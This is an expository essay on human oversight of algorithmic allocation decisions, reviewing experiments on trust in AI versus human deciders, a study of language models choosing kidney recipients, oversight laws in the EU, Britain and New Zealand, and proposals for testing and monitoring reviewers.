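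Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*, give a reply more relevant to allocation. They accept that spontaneous empathy favours people who are nearby and doesn't scale to large numbers. But they argue that empathising involves imagining what someone feels, which people can choose to do. Reason can therefore direct empathy towards those it would otherwise miss, and the resulting concern can support a sense of justice.

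Bloom doubts that anyone can empathise with more than one or two people at once. Even if he is right, a swap in a programme with fixed places involves only two people, so an agency could require the reviewer to read both files before making it. This would be harder on a waiting list, where moving one child up 50 places delays 50 others a little, and no single delay may seem serious enough to refuse the move. A rule could protect those 50 children better than asking the reviewer to empathise with them. For example, the reviewer might have to name a fact about the child that would justify the same move for any other child on the list who shared it.

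### Whom people want to decide

Many people want a human to decide about them, even if they think a machine would be more impartial. Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Can’t Be Charmed*, asked 118 people to imagine applying for jobs at two companies, one where a manager would decide using personal judgement and one where an AI program would decide. On average, participants rated the AI as more impartial (4.2 on a scale from −10 for the human to +10 for the AI), but 77% preferred the manager.

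Participants also thought they had a better chance of getting the job if the manager decided. One explained that a machine "doesn't take into account my charm". This suggests that some people want a human because they hope to be an exception. That is understandable in an applicant, but it is a poor reason to think the procedure is fair to everyone.

A larger experiment tested this with 369 people. In each of four situations (hiring, layoffs, university admission and loans), participants chose between an AI that ignored characteristics such as race and gender and a human who favoured certain groups. The researchers varied what participants knew about the human's bias.

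| What participants knew about the human | Chose the human | Chose the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Biased in their favour | 63% | 37% |
| Biased, but perhaps for or against them | 37% | 63% |
| Biased against them | 19% | 81% |

The middle row covers people who didn't know whether a bias would help them. It is the most useful row for designing a public system because these people have less reason to defend the bias. Most of them chose the AI. But the experiment guaranteed that the AI was impartial, which no agency can do. The hospital score that predicted cost, for example, did not use race but still ranked Black patients below equally sick white patients.

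Jauernig, Uhl and Walkowitz (2022) found that people preferred humans with discretion to algorithms that applied fixed principles. This doesn't contradict the table. A person with discretion can make an exception for an unusual case or for a friend, and participants' answers may depend on which of these they think of. Participants may also partly prefer discretion itself, whether a human or an algorithm exercises it.

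Preferences about who allocates healthcare can change too. In *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?*, Rolison, Gooding and colleagues first asked 50 people in Britain what they wanted from whoever decides which patients to treat first. The researchers identified four main qualities from these answers and a survey of 800 people. People credited human staff with more agency (the ability to think and plan) and more emotional experience, and computer programs with more ability to avoid bias and error. In three further experiments with a total of 930 people, participants compared or rated decision-makers whose performance varied. Preferences reversed in favour of the program when it performed better, especially at avoiding bias and error.

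Rolison and colleagues discuss earlier research by Longoni and colleagues, which found that people preferred a doctor even when they knew a program performed as well or better. Many participants worried that a program would miss what was unique about them, and their resistance weakened when the decision concerned an average person. But they learned only about overall performance, whereas Rolison's participants saw how each decision-maker performed on separate qualities.

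The findings differ largely because researchers asked different questions. People tend to say that a machine is more impartial than a human, but they tend to prefer being judged by a human unless they learn that the human may be biased against them or that the machine is better at particular things they value. A hospital surveying patients about whether they would accept an algorithm could therefore get either answer, depending on what information it gives them.

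The version with performance figures seems the best guide to an informed preference, but the missing-outcome problem means that few agencies have such figures.

### How much human involvement seems fair

Most agencies are choosing how much human involvement to have. In *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022) asked people to rate the fairness of four procedures for deciding where to send police, which pupils to admit to a school, and where to settle refugees. Each participant read about one level of human involvement.

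| Procedure | How it worked | Fairness rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | An official analysed each case and decided | In between |
| Algorithm with high human involvement | An official always made a separate analysis before deciding | Highest |
| Algorithm with low human involvement | An official usually relied on the algorithm and only sometimes made a separate analysis | In between |
| Algorithm alone | The algorithm decided and nobody could override it | Lowest |

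Participants' views on accuracy partly explain the ratings. They seem to have valued a procedure that used both sources of information and left a person in control. The order of the ratings was similar in all three settings, although participants thought human decisions were less fair in policing than in the other two.

The two middle ratings suggest that public approval can be a misleading measure of oversight. People rated an official who did all the work and one who usually accepted the algorithm's answer as about equally fair, although the latter is close to nominal review. They may have thought that the algorithm's accuracy made up for the official's inattention. But an agency could exploit this perception by adding a nominal reviewer, who might make the procedure seem fairer while changing almost no decisions.

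Perceived fairness is not the same as fairness of outcome. Participants rated these procedures without knowing the results, so they could not have judged whether equally needy people had equal chances. People can also judge algorithms too leniently. Rolison and colleagues cite research in which people were less likely to see bias in a racial or gender disparity when an algorithm had produced it than when a person had.

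An agency still has good reasons to care whether people see it as fair. People who think an authority treats them fairly are more likely to accept its decisions and obey its rules. A family that distrusts a housing office may not answer its questions honestly, which would make any score based on those answers less accurate.

In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) investigated what makes a human intervener seem fair. They interviewed 21 holiday rental hosts, then ran an experiment with 223 participants based on Amsterdam's proposed system for detecting illegal holiday rentals. Participants read about a city that made decisions using either an algorithm alone or an algorithm and a person. They rated the fairness of the process and the decision-maker's ability, benevolence (goodwill towards the people affected) and integrity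 (adherence to good principles).

Participants rated the combination higher on ability, integrity and benevolence, the quality closest to empathy, but only ability and integrity helped explain why it seemed fairer. If this holds elsewhere, an agency will gain more trust by showing that its reviewers are competent and follow consistent principles than by showing that they are kind.

This result calls for caution because the finding on integrity came from an exploratory analysis, and people may care more about kindness when they are ill than when a city is checking their holiday flat. Two earlier studies that Yurrita and colleagues review found no significant difference in perceived fairness between a fully automated process and one with a human supervisor. Another, by Nagtegaal, suggests that the format of the question matters here too. For complex tasks, people preferred a human with an algorithm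 to a human alone only when they saw both options side by side.

These studies also help distinguish between what people want from a decision and what they may be owed as individuals. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach draw on research that distinguishes how authorities reach decisions from how they treat people, including whether they show respect. An agency could keep a formula's ranking and still have someone explain it, listen to objections and treat the applicant with respect. The conversation would have to be able to change the result, or it would be a token gesture. At the least, the official should be able to correct factual errors and rerun the formula. That would give the applicant a real hearing without letting the official favour her over people with stronger claims.

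### Language models and kidney dilemmas

An agency might hope to replace a human reviewer's judgement with a language model, which can write sympathetically and weigh circumstances that a simple formula ignores. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared how several models and people chose between two invented patients who needed the same kidney. The patients' profiles listed facts such as age, drinking habits and number of dependants. These dilemmas leave out medical and logistical details that real allocation depends on, but the simple profiles make it easier to see which values a model applies.

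The models nearly always agreed with people when every fact favoured the same patient, but often disagreed when different facts favoured different patients. In one test, 289 people compared patients who differed in age, drinking and general health. They usually gave age more weight than drinking and chose the younger patient, but sometimes chose the older one if the younger one drank heavily and had a history of cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while one model each from Google and Meta always chose the lighter drinker.

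In the most disputed cases, models gave more weight to the years of life a transplant would add, while people gave more weight to time on the waiting list. Much of this difference reflects the familiar disagreement between allocating by benefit and allocating by other claims, so the models aren't necessarily wrong. A majority of survey participants can't settle that disagreement for a transplant system. Many people also counted drinking against a patient, and a hospital might have good reason to forbid doing so.

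The models' answers were also far more uniform than people's. In a set of 14 choices, 17% of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of answers from each model. This compares one model answering repeatedly with many different people, so a single doctor might be just as consistent. But an agency that replaced 100 reviewers with one model would lose the disagreement among them. Decisions about patients would no longer depend on which reviewer they got, but any mistaken value in the model would affect all of them.

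Uniformity also depends on the task. The small models that ranked homeless households in St. Louis were much less consistent, but they had to interpret long questionnaires, whereas the kidney profiles contained only a few facts.

Dickerson and colleagues tried to bring models closer to human judgement by training four of them further on 3,960 choices by 132 people. The best, a version of Qwen, went from predicting 58% of new choices by the same people to 77%. A decision tree trained on the same 3,960 choices reached 78%. For an agency that only wants to copy such choices, the tree would be cheaper and much easier to inspect.

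Human judgements were not fixed either. Some of the disputed cases came from research by Boerstler and colleagues, who studied how stable people's moral preferences were over several sessions. When people could choose to flip a coin, many did so in some cases, but the models rarely did. Further training made the models choose a coin flip more often, but more than 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had decided without one, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin.

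The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The dilemmas also leave out most of what empathy is supposed to add, because each profile was already complete and nobody could talk to the patient. One variation was closer to a reviewer's work because it replaced the option to flip a coin with "I need more information". The models rarely chose that either. A caseworker can phone the family before she decides, and the missing fact may settle the case without her having to weigh one person's life against another's.

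## Laws that require a human reviewer, and tests of whether the requirement works

The main laws on automated decisions require a person to be involved but mostly don't specify what that person must do. For example, a caseworker can phone a family before making a decision, but these laws don't require her to.

### European and British rules

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, for consent and for decisions that a national law authorises. The last exception matters most for welfare, because a government can pass such a law for its own agencies if the law includes safeguards.

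As in the American insurance laws, the word "solely" is a problem here because a person's signature could take a decision outside the rule. The EU's Court of Justice made the rule harder to avoid in this way in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied on it heavily. Corrêa and colleagues take the judgment to mean that a person's involvement must be significant and able to change the outcome. On that reading, a job centre whose clerks almost never change the computer's answer might be making solely automated decisions, even though a clerk handles every file.

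Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. These include AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits or healthcare, and AI that sorts emergency patients by urgency. The supplier must design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject its output and stop it. Under Article 26, the hospital or agency using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Neither article requires a person to examine every case. A formula like the one that cut home-care hours in Arkansas may fall outside the Act, which does not cover software that only applies rules people have written out in full.

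These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists both articles among the postponed parts of the Act. For AI built into medical devices and other regulated products, the duties start in August 2028.

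Britain inherited Article 22 and has since relaxed it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most solely automated decisions if the person affected can find out about the decision, comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, so they should still cover many decisions about disability benefits. The Act also treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it. That is a better test than whether a person signed off on the decision, but regulators and courts will have to work out what counts as meaningful.

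### New Zealand's automated benefit decisions

New Zealand has moved further towards automation. Its parliament passed a welfare bill on 29 May 2026, which became law on 4 June, according to New Zealand Parliament's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026). The law lets the Ministry of Social Development approve an automated system to "make any decision" under the provisions it specifies, "with appropriate safeguards", according to the text quoted in 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026). The ministry said the changes would not involve generative AI such as ChatGPT.

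Work and Income, the ministry's benefits service, makes millions of decisions a year. Its *Modernising our processes* describes many of them as simple and says that manual processing can delay payments. From 1 July the service could automate more "rules-based" decisions. Avoiding delays is a reasonable argument for automating some of them. If a rule gives the same answer whoever applies it, a human check may only make a family wait longer for its money.

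The Green Party (2026) objected that a computer cannot judge whether the rules fit a family's situation, and compared the law to Australia's Robodebt scheme. Robodebt's averaging method was a simple rule that the computer applied to everyone, so a rules-based decision is not necessarily safe to automate.

The government says the law strengthens existing safeguards and requires "appropriate human oversight", according to Ground News' *New law allowing automated benefit decisions to modernise welfare system, government says*. The public had little chance to ask what "appropriate" would mean, because Parliament passed the bill under urgency and skipped the committee stage where people can comment, as Crimp reports in *Govt pushing law change to allow AI to make benefit decisions*. The government had also blacked out parts of its impact statement, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Digital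 welfare dystopia reloading in New Zealand with new robo law*.

### The case that oversight laws do harm

Supporters of these laws expect a human reviewer to catch errors, take responsibility and consider circumstances that the algorithm ignores. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that most people cannot provide this oversight. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 relied on officials' discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input without precisely defining the term.

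Green's main evidence is that people are bad at telling when an algorithm is wrong. Police in London believed a facial-recognition system's matches were correct about three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode risk scores, but typically to detain people whose scores favored release, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explaining the algorithm's reasoning has not solved the problem, and in some experiments it made people trust wrong advice more. Green thinks the task itself is part of the difficulty, because agencies adopt an algorithm that predicts better than their staff and then ask the same staff to find its mistakes.

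His second objection is that promising human review makes it easier to adopt a bad tool. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, then responded to criticism by calling it a "second opinion" that staff would review. The promise can also shift blame to the people with the least control over the tool. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although police leaders had chosen to use the system.

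The first objection is too strong as a general claim. Much of Green's evidence on officials comes from police and courts, and he acknowledges that Allegheny County's screeners corrected many faulty scores. The Colorado trial, published later, found less harm to children when teams could see a score. In both places, workers knew what the caller had alleged, which the score left out, whereas a police officer comparing two photographs has no such extra information.

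Working conditions also affect how much people rely on a machine. Research reviewed in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that time pressure and complex tasks can make people rely on it too much, while having to answer for their decisions makes them rely on it less. Corrêa and colleagues accept that oversight cannot fix a bad system, but they think research on these conditions can improve oversight. They criticise the AI Act for concentrating on technical features, such as the overseer's screen, while not explicitly requiring organisational measures. The supplier designs those features but may not know the office where people will use them, and the Act does not require it to work with the agency on them before the system goes into use.

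These replies do not fully answer Green's second objection. Allegheny County defended its tool partly by saying that workers were willing to use their discretion, and later studies gave some support to that claim. Another agency could make the same claim without any evidence, and the laws above would give it little reason to collect any.

### Professionals with a discriminatory adviser

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested whether professionals would correct a biased model. They recruited 1,411 human resources or banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and played a game in which they could repay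 a loan or keep the money. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

About a third of the professionals decided without advice from a model. Another third saw advice from a "generic" model that used gender and nationality. It favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The rest saw advice from a "fair" model that used neither. The researchers told the professionals who saw advice which model it came from, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

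Despite the warning, professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women, but those with the generic model favoured men. The generic model also influenced choices against Italians. With the fair model, the gender difference disappeared but the nationality bias did not.

The professionals often overrode the model. Even when it graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following its advice. Their overrides didn't remove the model's bias or lead them to choose better applicants, so frequent overrides are poor evidence of good review.

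The payment scheme may have weakened the professionals' resistance to the generic model. The researchers report that this model was right about 91% of the time and the fair one about 85%, so professionals had a financial reason to follow the biased advice. But staff in real organisations face similar pressures. The researchers interviewed 13 participants and found that they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the advice.

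Another limit is that the professionals saw the same facts about each applicant that the generic model used. They couldn't interview anyone or look up a record, so the experiment tests whether people correct a model's bias, but not whether they add context the model lacks.

In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people in the Netherlands defer to algorithms (automation bias) and whether they follow advice more readily when it matches stereotypes (selective adherence). Participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. But they followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority,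 whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

A later experiment with civil servants again found no automation bias, and also no selective adherence. The evidence for selective adherence is therefore weaker for officials than for the earlier participants. The experiment took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which the researchers think had made officials more alert to discrimination.

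Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, found a related pattern among Dutch police officers, who followed a mock policing system when its advice matched their intuition. Explanations made no difference to their trust. Such officers might reject faulty advice out of good judgement, but they might also reject fair advice out of prejudice.

These experiments covered hiring, lending, teachers and policing, not healthcare or welfare, so they are only indirect evidence about triage nurses and benefits officers.

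### When people with AI beat the better of the two

A law that requires a reviewer may also make decisions less accurate. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and people with AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same with newer experiments on generative AI. The table gives the average differences in performance, in standard deviations.

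| People with AI, compared with | 2024 review | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 better | 0.53 better |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | 0.23 worse | 0.35 worse |

The 2024 average combines gains and losses. When people alone did better than the AI, people working with the AI beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI alone did better than people, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. In one experiment, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. In a similar experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, but the AI alone was right 73% of the time.

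The same reviewer can reduce errors with one algorithm and increase them with another. Suppose an algorithm gets 100 of 1,000 decisions wrong, and a reviewer corrects 70% of the errors but also overturns 15% of the correct decisions. She fixes 70 decisions and spoils 135, so the number of errors rises from 100 to 165. To reduce errors, she would have to spoil fewer than 70 of the 900 correct decisions, or about 8%. If the algorithm had got 300 decisions wrong, she would have fixed 210 and spoiled 105, and errors would have fallen to 195.

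The 2024 figures use the better performer in each experiment, human or algorithm, as the benchmark. An agency rarely knows in advance whether its staff or its algorithm is better, and it may disagree with its critics about what "better" means. Picking the winner after an experiment also makes the benchmark slightly too high, because luck helps decide which one looks better. Some of the experiments involved doctors, but the average covers many unrelated tasks and does not isolate healthcare or welfare.

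The 2026 update covers 420 papers, but its relevance to allocation is limited. It excluded experiments with simple predictive models, a category that includes many allocation scores, and only 171 of its 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

Still, both reviews favour dividing the work between the person and the AI over having each make the whole decision. The 2024 review found only three experiments that assigned parts of the task in advance, too few for a clear result. In the update, dividing the work was associated with better performance, though Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as an idea to test. The Colorado arrangement was similar, with the model summarising the family's past and the team judging the new allegation.

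### Human review only on appeal

If reviewers tend to make good decisions worse, an agency could ask them to review fewer. Cohen and colleagues give this risk as one reason for having humans review decisions only on appeal. Britain's 2025 law comes close to this, since it allows many automated decisions and lets people request human review afterwards.

Cohen and colleagues borrow several features from American courts. An appeal court defers to a trial judge's findings more on some questions than on others. Similarly, a hospital's reviewer might change an algorithm's reading of an X-ray only for a clear error, but decide independently whether the algorithm treats patients fairly. They also suggest a central panel to hear appeals about the same algorithm. A panel that saw many cases might have noticed the racial bias in the hospital score that predicted cost.

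However, the panel would see only the people who appeal. Green objects that a right to later review puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to request a review. Cohen and colleagues consider fees or penalties to discourage weak appeals, but also free help and a reward for winning. A fee seems a bad idea for welfare because it would deter people with little money, whether or not they had a good case.

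Unequal appeals can widen a gap between groups even if the panel never makes a mistake. In the home-visit example, the algorithm missed 18 needy people in group A and 22 in group B. Suppose 12 of the missed people in group A appeal but only four in group B do, every appeal succeeds, and the department finds extra money so that nobody loses a place. The programme now reaches 54 of the 60 needy people in group A (90%) and 22 of the 40 in group B (55%). It serves 16 more needy people, but the gap grows from 25 to 35 percentage points.

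Cohen and colleagues think appeals are particularly useful for scarce resources such as organs, but in those cases the panel would also need to hear the case for the people a successful appeal would displace.

### Evidence before an agency uses the tool

Green proposes that an agency be allowed to rely on human oversight only after it shows that the oversight works. The agency would first have to justify using the algorithm. It would then test how people use the algorithm, first with members of the public, who are easier to recruit, and then with its own staff. It would publish the results, and the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires similar approval from its city council for surveillance technology.

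Green would leave decisions mostly to an algorithm when they need little discretion and tests show that the algorithm is reliable. He would leave them entirely to people when they need a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable. Between these extremes, he would start with people alone and add the algorithm only if tests showed that it improved their decisions.

An agency could run a basic test by planting errors in some of the algorithm's recommendations on old files, giving the files to caseworkers, and counting both the errors they catch and the correct recommendations they overturn. Counting only the caught errors would make the reviewer in the example above look good. The agency could also try changes to the procedure, such as having caseworkers make a provisional decision before they see the algorithm's advice. Some experiments have found that people use an algorithm better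 this way.

Such a test would miss some problems. Polish clerks lacked time and feared their supervisors, and neither pressure would affect them while they reviewed 50 sample files in a quiet room. The agency would have to give participants a normal workload and apply the usual rules on overrides. The test also could not show whether better decisions improved people's lives. The Colorado trial could measure that, but it took 17 months and involved thousands of children. A test with old files is much quicker and easier to run, and it could at least stop an agency from relying on reviewers who make decisions worse.

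### Monitoring overrides by group

Green also wants agencies to keep checking a tool after they start using it, including whether staff override it differently for different racial groups. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend regular bias checks, and feedback to staff on how their decisions turned out. An agency can start by comparing people with similar scores in the records it already has.

Suppose reviewers see 200 refused applicants from each of two groups, all with similar scores. They overturn 20 refusals in one group and eight in the other. A gap that large would arise by chance only 2% or 3% of the time, so the agency should investigate. If one reviewer had handled a quarter of these cases and overturned five refusals in the first group and two in the second, the gap could easily be luck. An agency can therefore detect a pattern across an office long before it can show that a particular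 official is biased.

A clear gap in override rates between two groups could mean that reviewers accept excuses from one group that they reject from the other, which would be selective adherence. It could also mean that they are correcting a score that is too low for one group, in which case equal override rates would leave the bias in place. In Allegheny County, reviewers' unequal departures from the score kept the racial gap smaller than it would have been under the score alone. To tell these explanations apart, an auditor would have to reread a sample of files from both groups, including the refusals that nobody overturned.
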